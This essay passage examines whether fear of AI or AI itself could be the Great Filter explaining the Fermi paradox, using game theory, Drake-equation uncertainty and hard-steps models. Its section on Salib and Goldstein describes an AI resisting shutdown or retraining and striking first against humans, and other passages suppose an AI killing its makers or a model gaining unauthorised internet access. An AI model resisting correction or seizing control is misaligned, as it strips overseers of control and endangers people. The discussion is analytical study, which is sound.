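Enhancement could recreate the original problem, though. If a small group improved itself first, everyone else would face superior minds whose goals they couldn't check. A species that enhanced all its members gradually would reduce this risk, but it would need unusual cooperation or a government strong enough to stop anyone from going faster.

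### A ruler who lives for a thousand years

In the comments on Raiden's post, James Miller proposed a more extreme exception. He asked what kind of filter could destroy an industrialised planet ruled by a king who was like Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, but lived for a thousand Earth years. Such a ruler could block research into any technology he considered dangerous.

Turchin, another commenter, had argued that about a hundred different risks might arise within a short time and interact. A civilisation needs safe AI as soon as possible to protect it from engineered diseases and dangerous nanotechnology, but it also needs as long as possible to make the AI safe. Perhaps no civilisation could solve such a complex problem in time. In reply to Miller, Turchin suggested that even banning most technologies might be too simple to work.

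The conflict between haste and caution is real, but it need not be fatal almost everywhere. Suppose that building AI now would destroy a civilisation 90% of the time, and that every twenty years of research halves this risk. Suppose also that other technologies destroy 1% of the waiting civilisations each year. If a civilisation delays AI by T years, its chance of surviving both the delay and the AI is

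0.99^T × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5^(T/20))

With no delay, the chance of survival is 10%. It rises to about 52% with a forty-year delay, then falls with longer delays. If the other technologies destroyed 10% of waiting civilisations each year instead, the best delay would be about five years, and 14% would survive. These risks are invented, but they show that interaction between risks isn't enough on its own to make nearly every civilisation fail. For that to happen, the remaining risks would have to be overwhelming even under the best policy, or almost no civilisation could follow it.

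Bostrom gives Turchin some support. He calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising", because almost all inventive activity would have to stop. But his example of a failed ban relies on human habits. In it, the secret of an easily made bomb gets out because physicists like to impress their colleagues and unhappy employees talk. A ruler who had governed a more obedient species for a thousand years might be better at enforcing a ban.

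Such a ruler could succeed, however, without the civilisation ever becoming detectable from other stars. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a form of existential catastrophe. Ćirković considers the possibility that civilisations become permanent totalitarian states, perhaps to avoid destroying themselves, and take no interest in the rest of the universe. He adds that some of these states might expand aggressively. Miller's planet is therefore an exception only if its ruler, or someone later, allows starships.

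Bostrom points out that a civilisation could stay at home for fifty thousand years and then decide to leave, and the delay would be too short to matter. Miller thought that Turchin was probably right if such risks had destroyed fewer than a hundred civilisations in the Galaxy, but not if they had destroyed more than about ten thousand. Turchin himself leaned towards the view that Earth-like planets are rare, and admitted that a single self-copying probe could undo his explanation.

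### Another attempt

A civilisation that fails may not be the last on its planet. Bostrom cites the fall of the Roman Empire and of the Maya to show that collapse has been common on Earth, but a collapse that delays space travel by a few thousand years does not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. On a planet billions of years older than ours, a species could have failed a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

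The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that one attempt leads to a civilisation that spreads, and let r be the chance that somebody on the planet can try again after a failure. If these chances stay the same each time, the probability that the planet eventually succeeds is

q / (1 − r(1 − q))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q) and nobody gets a second attempt, only 1% of planets succeed. If the chance of another attempt after each failure (r) is 90%, about 9% succeed, and if it is 99%, about half do. A disaster that is a severe filter for one civilisation can therefore be a weak one over the life of a planet.

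The chances may change from one attempt to the next. Survivors might remember what went wrong and take more care, though the first civilisation might also have used up the fuels and ores that were easiest to extract. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, survivors remember how to make it, or their descendants rediscover it when they take up nuclear physics again. If failure comes from a permanent fact, such as a control problem that nobody can solve, q may stay at zero for every civilisation that builds AI, but if it comes from bad luck or bad politics, each new attempt is another chance to escape.

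Extinction might not end the attempts either, because another species might develop technology later. Brin notes that apes and dolphins reached similar levels of intelligence although they are only distantly related. Complex life on Earth may have several hundred million years left, and the large dinosaurs died out only 66 million years ago. A war or an engineered disease would have to destroy each new civilisation in turn. A surviving AI could prevent new civilisations by guarding the planet, but it would have to do so for hundreds of millions of years without sending out anything we could see.

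## Would every civilisation fear AI, and would fear ruin it or save it?

A species clever enough to build AI is probably also clever enough to worry about it. If nearly all civilisations became afraid and reacted in the same way, fear itself could be the common cause that a filter needs. A frightened civilisation could act in three ways:

1. **Restraint.** It slows down or stops until it knows how to build AI safely, and it survives.
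2. **Attack.** It strikes at a rival that is building AI, or at the AI, and the resulting war destroys it.
3. **Permanent ban.** It gives up AI and everything that might lead to AI, and never advances far enough for anyone to see it.

Restraint can't explain the silence, because a civilisation that survives may later spread. Attacks or permanent bans could explain it, but only if one or the other happened in almost every civilisation that feared AI. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, finds it hard to believe that hostile AI would destroy nearly every advanced civilisation. Fear of AI is an even less plausible filter, because it would have to arise almost everywhere and then almost always lead to ruin.

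### A danger that nobody fears

In a comment on Raiden's post, the economist James Miller argued that fear counts against AI as the filter. Many humans fear AI, he wrote, so other intelligent species might fear it too and consider not building it. He thought the filter was more likely to be "something that no one fears but most industrialized species do". His example was a universe much like ours in which building a radio destroys the planet, because of a quirk of physics that no species discovers until it has solved string theory. Species there would build radios long before they learned of the danger.

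The strength of this argument depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose we initially think the filter is a thousand times likelier to be AI than some unforeseen danger, and that each civilisation has a 1% chance of not building AI and later becoming visible, whereas none escapes the unforeseen danger. If there have been 1,000 civilisations, the chance that AI would have left them all silent is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. The silence would then make the unforeseen danger about 23 times likelier than AI. If there have been only 100 civilisations, that chance is 37%, and AI remains about 370 times likelier than the unforeseen danger.

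The 1% figure is invented, and one could object that fear doesn't make anyone hold back. The people who build AI are among those who fear it most. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Fear restrains a civilisation only if the frightened can make everyone else stop, which is difficult when rivals are racing. But Miller needs fear to work on only a few planets, and a species with no rivals, or with one government, might find it much easier to stop.

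Raiden replied that a flawed proof of safety might still convince researchers, and said this was probably similar to Miller's unpredictable physics. The two are similar, so Raiden concedes a good deal. A civilisation that trusts the proof no longer fears the AI when it switches it on, and it dies of a mistake that nobody foresaw. AI can still be the filter, but only if almost every cautious species accepts a bad proof. Some might wait for a second proof by a different method, or keep checking the first for a million years and find a flaw that human mathematicians had missed for ten.

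### Death in Damascus

Perhaps foresight doesn't help, because whatever a sensible species decides to do turns out to be fatal. Shulman (2012), in *Future filter fatalism*, compared a filter in our future to a puzzle by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In a later version, Death visits you in Damascus and announces that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted your choice yesterday and is never wrong, so he will be waiting in whichever city you choose. One proposed solution is to decide by flipping a truly random coin, which gives you an even chance of survival if Death can't predict it.

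Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, apply this to civilisations. Nobody is predicting what humanity will do, but if humanity is typical, earlier civilisations probably reasoned as we do and made the choices we are about to make. If a late filter destroyed them all, our best plan is probably the one that killed them. We can't tell which part of it was fatal. The mistake may have been building AI, or it may have been refusing to build it, if only AI could have controlled engineered diseases and other dangers. They cite a milder version of the argument by Miller and D. Felton, in which other civilisations are most likely to have tried the safeguards that are cheap and promising, so the silence should lower our confidence in those safeguards.

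Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity could escape by choosing its path at random. A quantum random number generator might decide which technologies to give up, how fast to develop the rest, or whether the world order should be democratic or totalitarian. They acknowledge that this can save only about one civilisation in N, where N is the number that the filter destroyed. If it saved one in ten, and a hundred had reached our stage, we should see about ten survivors, but we see none. For a hundred civilisations, they propose about seven random yes-or-no choices, which give 128 possible paths and at best about a 1% chance of finding a safe one.

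A chance of 1% is better than none, but whether the gamble makes sense depends on how sure we are that such a filter exists. Let c be our confidence that it does, and that it kills everyone who follows the obvious plan. If there is no such filter, let s be the chance of surviving with the obvious plan and r the lower chance of surviving with a random one. Randomising is better only if

c/N > (1 − c)(s − r)

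If s is 80% and r is 60%, c has to be above 95% for randomising to be worthwhile with a hundred dead civilisations, and above 99.95% with 10,000. The silence alone can't justify such confidence, because life may be rare. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that the method makes sense only if we are sure that the other explanations are false, and they call it a last resort, "a plan D".

They also recognise a second problem. If every civilisation randomised in this way, most would die from their strange choices, and randomising would itself become the filter. They therefore propose that each civilisation first toss a coin to decide whether to randomise at all. About half would then follow their best plan, so randomising could not be what killed everyone. This protects civilisations as a group, but it gives any one of them only the average of the two plans' chances of survival, which can't exceed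 the chance under the better plan.

The conflict between what is good for one civilisation and what is good for all of them is clearest in an example Vladimir Slepnev gave in a comment on the forum post that became the paper, *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. You are about to take an exam whose only question is what fruit the examiner is thinking of. A student as clever as you has already failed, probably by saying "apple", so you should say something else. If N students have failed, you should skip the N most likely answers and give the next one. Slepnev at first concluded that randomising was pointless, but then realised that it can make sense if you don't know whether you are first or second.

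Suppose there are two students, and the answer has a 60% chance of being "apple" and a 40% chance of being "pear". If both say "apple", there is a 60% chance that at least one passes. If each independently says "apple" 60% of the time, that chance rises to 76%, but each student's own chance of passing falls from 60% to 52%. Randomising makes it more likely that somebody passes, but some students fail who would have passed with the obvious answer. If the students knew their places in the queue, one could say "apple" and the other "pear", and one of them would be certain to pass. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that civilisations might use the age of the universe as a rough substitute for a place in the queue.

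The remedy also requires the whole civilisation to obey the result. Otherwise, some group will eventually build whatever is fatal. A civilisation that could enforce a random choice on everyone could also enforce a careful one, so it would already have the ability that restraint requires, which most frightened civilisations may lack.

The paper is less relevant to AI than it first appears, because Turchin and Yampolskiy leave AI off their list of technologies to consider giving up. They do so partly because they share Hanson's doubt that AI could be the filter, and partly because safe AI might deal with the other dangers.

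### When fear leads to attack

In Garrett's account, AI makes wars more dangerous by automating weapons. Fear could also lead two sides to go to war over AI, depending on what each stands to gain and what it expects the other to do.

In this example, two sides must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to attack or keep the peace. The table gives the value of each outcome to the side choosing.

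| | The rival keeps the peace | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Both sides do best if neither attacks. But a side that expects an attack should strike as well, because 1 is better than 0. Let q be the probability that the rival will attack. Attacking is the better choice if

3(1 − q) + q > 4(1 − q)

which is true when q is greater than one half. Peace is stable if both sides expect peace, and war is stable if both expect war. A side can therefore be quite afraid, and put the chance of an attack at 40%, and still do better by keeping the peace.

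Each side's fear can increase the other's, though. If I suspect that you are afraid of me, I have more reason to expect you to attack, and you can reason the same way about me. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. This reasoning could push two sides past the threshold even if both want peace, but being able to inspect each other's forces could bring them back below it.

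The threshold depends on the stakes. If a peaceful rival could retaliate, so that attacking it was worth only 1 instead of 3, attack would be better only when q was above 75%. If instead peace was worth only 2, attack would be better whatever the rival did, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack even though both would prefer peace to war.

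AI could push rival states towards conflict or restraint. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project, first by hacking and then, if that failed, by bombing. A state that expects permanent defeat once its rival finishes has little reason to value peace in the meantime, which pushes the game towards the prisoner's dilemma. But Hendrycks and his co-authors regard the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, because neither state gains much by starting a reckless project if it knows the other would sabotage it.

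Sabotage that destroys only computers would delay AI without killing a civilisation, and might give it time to make AI safe. To act as a filter, the attack would have to grow into a war from which nobody recovered. The speed of automated decisions, which worries Garrett, makes this more likely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Liao also says there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war.

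The other possible opponent is the AI. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans and AIs with different goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they disliked, the AI would want to prevent this, and each would have reason to act first. They propose giving AIs some legal rights, chiefly to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade as long as they stayed at peace, and those gains might be worth more than anything they could get by attacking.

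This is plausible while humans have something the AI wants to buy. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that could take over the whole economy and run it better, since it would gain little from trade compared with what it could seize. But a species might well make such a bargain early, before its AIs became that powerful, and some species might never see AIs as opponents.

Even if war between AI and its makers were common, it would explain the Fermi paradox only if, on practically every planet where fear led to war, both sides died out or the winner stayed undetectable.

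### A ban that has to last for ever

A permanent ban would not require a war, and *Beware future filters* considers something close to one (Hanson, 2010). Astronomers can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the whole filter must reduce the chance of a star producing one by a factor of more than 10^20. If even a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, it reduces our chance of spreading by a factor of more than 100, to less than 1%. Hanson points out that this could be true if, for example, we are more than 99% likely to keep trying for ever to stop any such expansion, and to succeed.

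Keeping a ban on AI for ever would be difficult. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations ban AI, that each could last for 100 million years, and that any of them would become visible if its ban ended. For an even chance that all the bans hold, each ban's risk of ending can be no more than about one in 144 billion per year. Some civilisations might end their bans and then die out before they spread. If only one in a hundred of those that ended their bans became visible, the tolerable risk would be a hundred times higher, but still only about one in 1.4 billion per year.

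No human ban has come close to this. The most famous case of a society giving up a powerful technology is Japan, which learnt to make firearms after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543. Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s, its government restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths, and guns lost most of their military importance during more than two centuries of peace. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story well known, but historians have since pointed out that the guns never disappeared, because villagers kept many to scare animals away from crops.

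Japan's policy suited a government that had no strong enemies at home and little contact with the outside world. It ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853, when the country began to rearm with modern weapons. A civilisation with a single government would have no foreign rivals, so its ban might last much longer than Japan's. But the ban would still have to survive every rebellion, reform and change of taste for millions of years.

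Human cloning is a more recent example of restraint. Many countries outlawed the cloning of babies after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has shown that they have cloned one, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later. The restraint has never covered the whole technology, since several countries allow researchers to clone human embryos for stem cells. It has also been relatively easy, because a country without cloned babies doesn't lose wars or markets to a country that has them, and the same can hardly be true of AI.

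A civilisation that banned superintelligence but kept simpler machines could still launch self-copying probes and spread through the Galaxy, only more slowly. A ban on AI would therefore act as a filter only if it also stopped nearly all technical progress or forbade expansion.

Turchin and Yampolskiy report Paul Almond's suggestion that civilisations hide because they fear the filter. Each would stay hidden unless it found good evidence that no filter lay ahead. Almond reasons that similar civilisations make similar decisions, so if we choose to hide, that is evidence that others have too, and the silence no longer suggests that they died. Civilisations could keep all their technology under this policy, provided they used it discreetly. But our choice doesn't cause anyone else's, and the explanation works only if practically every civilisation has heard of the argument, accepts it and stays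 hidden for as long as it survives.

### Is fear universal?

Nearly all living things on Earth defend themselves against danger in some way. Bacteria swim away from harmful chemicals, and animals as different as flies, octopuses and mice freeze, flee or fight when threatened. Creatures that ignore danger leave fewer descendants, and this should be as true on other planets as it is here. These animals may not all feel afraid, but the Fermi question depends only on behaviour.

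Animals vary far more in what they fear. Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos Islands so tame that he could push a hawk off a branch with the end of his gun. In a 1989 experiment, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory monkeys films edited so that other monkeys seemed terrified of a toy snake or of flowers. The watching monkeys learnt to fear the snake but not the flowers. Animals seem to learn most easily to fear things that threatened their ancestors, which computers did not.

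A species would therefore have to come to fear advanced AI largely by reasoning, or by noticing that AI resembled something it already feared, such as a powerful stranger. Social animals that live among rivals might see the resemblance sooner than solitary animals or colonies whose members never fight one another. Any of them could lose their fear if an AI was helpful for decades before it became dangerous.

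There may also be a selection effect. Very fearful species might never experiment with fire, explosives or electricity, so they would never get close to building AI. The species that do get close would then be bolder than average and less inclined to ban AI.

Concern about AI varies widely even among humans. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Ipsos found a similar divide that year, with people in English-speaking countries more nervous about AI and people in much of Asia more enthusiastic. Their attitudes differ this much even though they share a biology and largely use the same products.

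Neither survey measures fear of extinction. Concern about AI in daily life can mean worry about jobs, privacy or false information, so a society can be alarmed about AI without fearing that it will destroy them. Evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. It also reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because of the electricity and water they use.

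The surveys also suggest that public concern is a poor guide to what a country does. The United States is among the most worried countries Pew surveyed, but American companies lead the development of AI.

### How people responded in 2026

Within a few months in 2026, people tried brief forms of restraint and proposed a permanent ban, while the most powerful government involved refused to slow down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said this decision was independent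 of any safety incident.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company's leaders saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026) gives human control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

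OpenAI's proposal is meant to make the disadvantages of restraint acceptable, but it has obvious gaps. As InfoCom notes, it doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published for its own models.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. When the bill appeared in September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to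 pass. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported it and said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Even if Congress passed this bill, its ban would be too weak to silence a civilisation. It would allow advanced AI with federal approval and apply to only one country, and a later Congress could repeal it.

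President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI but also says that "we have to be careful", VOA reports. In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety. The Democrats will control Congress from January, but Associated Press expects them to struggle to regulate AI, because legislation is slow and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back.

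In the attack game, relations between the United States and China have some features that favour peace and others that favour war. The two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that the two sides would exchange ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Such a channel could lower each side's estimate of q by making an accident easier to tell from an attack.

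Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is much less specific. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

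Fear of AI also gives the two countries a reason to race. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He presents the military understanding as separate from this competition, but a country hurrying to stay ahead of a dangerous rival has less time to make its own AI safe.

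## Can the silence be explained without a filter at AI?

To explain the silence, an AI filter has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches it, whether through fear, competition or a control problem that nobody can solve. Other explanations don't require civilisations to have anything in common. Civilisations may be very few, or so far away that no sign of them has reached us yet.

### Multiplying guesses

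The silence is puzzling only if we expect many civilisations, and that expectation usually comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this treats every guess as certain, and that this false certainty creates the paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of none is about 3.7 × 10^-44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21%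 of cases.

Both methods give an average of 100 civilisations, but in the second a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the average, and the median is only about nine. A few low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty, and it is not unusual for several of the nine to be low at once.

The real factors are far more uncertain than this. Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. When Sandberg and colleagues took these estimates apart and recombined the values for each factor at random, they found a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. (They count humanity as alone in the Galaxy when the expected number of civilisations there is below one.)

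They then chose their own ranges, such as 100 years to 10 billion years for L. For the origin of life they set a generous median rate of one event per habitable planet, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. The resulting number of civilisations in the Galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The chance that we are alone depends on which observations we take into account.

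| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No permanent settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that some civilisations would have settled the Galaxy if they existed, but an AI filter is one possible reason they might not have. The 52% figure does not depend on this assumption.

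### How good are the ranges?

Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, where the evidence is an analogy with proteins. If a protein had to find its folded shape by trying every arrangement at random, it would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because they evolved to do so. The first living molecules had no prior evolution to help them, so they may have needed an astronomically unlikely accident, or chemistry may have provided a short cut that nobody has found. The analogy shows that life could be extremely rare, but not how likely that is.

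The assumed spread for the origin of life affects the estimate for the observable universe more than the one for the Galaxy. If we reduce that spread from 50 orders of magnitude to 5 and keep all the other ranges, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy is still roughly 30%, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe falls to about 1%.

Critics have also complained of "garbage in, garbage out", because the first calculation reuses published guesses that Sandberg and colleagues themselves consider overconfident. Sandberg replies in an FAQ about the paper that these guesses are probably biased towards optimism, since sceptics write fewer papers, and that even they leave a fair chance of an empty galaxy. He calls the second set of ranges "at least our own garbage, not recycled garbage". Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel objected that the factors may not be independent. Sandberg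 and colleagues checked two possible causes of dependence, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

Their method also shows that when we see no one, we should revise the most uncertain factors most. Depending on the observation, the median fraction of suitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, whereas the median L falls by about half at most. Given these ranges, the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, rather than evidence for the short L that Garrett's AI filter predicts. That would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early factors to less than seven orders of magnitude.

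### Luck or oxygen?

So far the case for rarity rests on ignorance, but in 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued for it from the Earth's history. How long evolution takes to produce intelligence and how long a star keeps a planet habitable depend on unrelated processes, so we would expect the two times to be very different. Yet humans appeared about four billion years after the Earth became habitable and about one billion years before the Sun's growing heat is likely to make complex life impossible.

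If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do mostly produce it late in their star's life. Carter concluded that intelligence depends on steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available.

The dates can also be used to estimate roughly how many such steps there were. On planets that complete all n hard steps within a habitable period T, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, as does the time left over at the end. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies this with a T of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years remaining imply an n of about 4, while the 0.4 billion years before life appeared imply about 12. The paper uses a rough middle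 value of at least 6.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical model in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. For each step they considered typical times from less than an hour up to 10^19 years, with every order of magnitude equally likely beforehand, and compared them with the dates in the fossil record. Very short times fit badly, but very long times all fit about equally well, because a planet has observers to study its fossils only if every step succeeded there.

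In one version, the steps are the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence. Before considering the dates, the probability that a planet like Earth has better than a 1% chance of reaching intelligence in time is 27%. Considering the dates lowers that probability to about 0.2% and raises the probability that this chance is below one in a trillion from 49% to 94%.

That 49% shows how pessimistic the model is before it uses any evidence, and we can't tell from the dates whether a step typically takes a trillion years or a billion times longer. But the general conclusion is more robust than the exact figures. To reach even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of arising, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to assume in advance that no step typically takes more than about 40 billion years. They would also get the opposite result if they adopted the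 self-indication assumption, which weights hypotheses by how many observers in our situation they predict.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. People usually identify a step as hard because it seems to have happened only once, but there are other ways to explain that. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving fossils, the first species to succeed may have kept out later ones, or success may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. For example, life added oxygen to the air, which would have prevented life from starting again in the same way.

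Plants show how easily we could miss a second example. Their cells contain structures descended from free-living bacteria that merged with their ancestors more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought this kind of merger had happened only once. Only three species of amoeba with these structures are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If those amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

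Mills and colleagues suggest that each step happened once the environment allowed it. Humans need at least half the present level of oxygen, and fire needs almost 90%. The air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, humans arrived late because the air took so long to become breathable.

This is a plausible alternative, and its proponents don't claim to have disproved hard steps. But it partly moves Carter's coincidence from biology to geology, because it leaves unexplained why oxygen took most of the planet's habitable life to build up. If that was unlikely, it was a hard step too. If it was likely, and happens faster on other planets, there should be many civilisations much older than ours, which makes the silence more puzzling. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had modelled a case in which the last two steps had to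 wait for oxygen, and still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance was below one in a trillion, but that figure again depends heavily on the very long times allowed by their starting assumptions.

The dispute matters for AI because the more of the silence early filters explain, the less a late filter is needed. If Mills and colleagues were wrong about every step, there would be little left for AI to explain. If they were right, many more civilisations would reach the point of building AI, and something would have to stop them or hide them.

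### Expansion at close to the speed of light

Even a universe full of expanding civilisations could look empty to us. Hanson and colleagues reach this conclusion by asking why humans exist so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. If a civilisation arises only after n hard steps, the chance of completing them within a time t grows as t^n. Civilisations are therefore far more likely to arise on long-lived planets, and most should appear in the distant future. With six steps, humans are among roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years.

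Their answer is that some civilisations become "grabby", meaning that they spread steadily in all directions, visibly change the space they occupy and keep it until they meet another grabby civilisation. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no empty region is left for a civilisation like ours to arise in, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have come early.

The model has three parameters:

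1. **The power n** describes how steeply the chance that a grabby civilisation appears rises with time. It comes from the number of hard steps, and plausible values run from 3 to 12.
2. **The rate** describes how often they appear. To estimate it, the model treats the present as a typical date for one to begin, since humanity might become grabby within ten million years.
3. **The speed** of expansion is the same for all of them. The evidence for it is that we see none.

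By the resulting estimates, grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies and already hold 40% to 50% of the universe. They expand at more than half the speed of light, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to two billion years.

The high speed explains why we don't see them. Suppose that a civilisation starts to expand D light years away, at a fraction b of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the light from its beginning reaches us after D years and its frontier arrives after D/b years. We can therefore see it coming for

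D(1/b − 1) years

If a civilisation began expanding towards us from a billion light years away, we could see it coming for a billion years if it travelled at half the speed of light, but for only about ten million years if it travelled at 99%. Until its light reaches us, the sky looks empty even though the civilisation is already on its way. After its frontier arrives, a young species like ours would no longer see an untouched sky. Slower civilisations would be visible for much longer before they arrived, and their territories would typically look larger than the full moon. We see no such territories, so Hanson and colleagues consider speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely.

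A successor AI that killed its makers and then spread at nearly the speed of light would also be a grabby civilisation, so Hanson's earlier remark that such a disaster "should be visible" would be true only for observers at the right place and time. AI might therefore be killing its makers in many distant galaxies unseen by us. But the silence would be due to distance and timing rather than the killing, because makers who survived and spread at the same speed would be equally invisible.

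An AI filter could still determine how many civilisations become grabby. With n at 6 and expansion close to the speed of light, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 fail or stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. If AI stopped 99 in 100, our galaxy would probably never have had another civilisation for AI to destroy.

The model has several weak points. Its power n comes from hard steps, so the model loses much of its basis if Mills and colleagues are right. It also requires very fast travel. A kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries about 3,000 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 1%, the speed of Ivliev's probes. Ivliev accepts that the model limits how densely expanding civilisations can be spread, but questions whether their expansion would be visible. If it isn't, we can't infer how fast they travel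 from the empty sky.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the idea plausible but points out another gap. If these civilisations eventually fill the universe, there will probably be trillions of times more experiences inside them than outside, so it is odd that ours are among the few outside. Hanson takes it as given that we are humans at an early stage, and explains the other observations from there.

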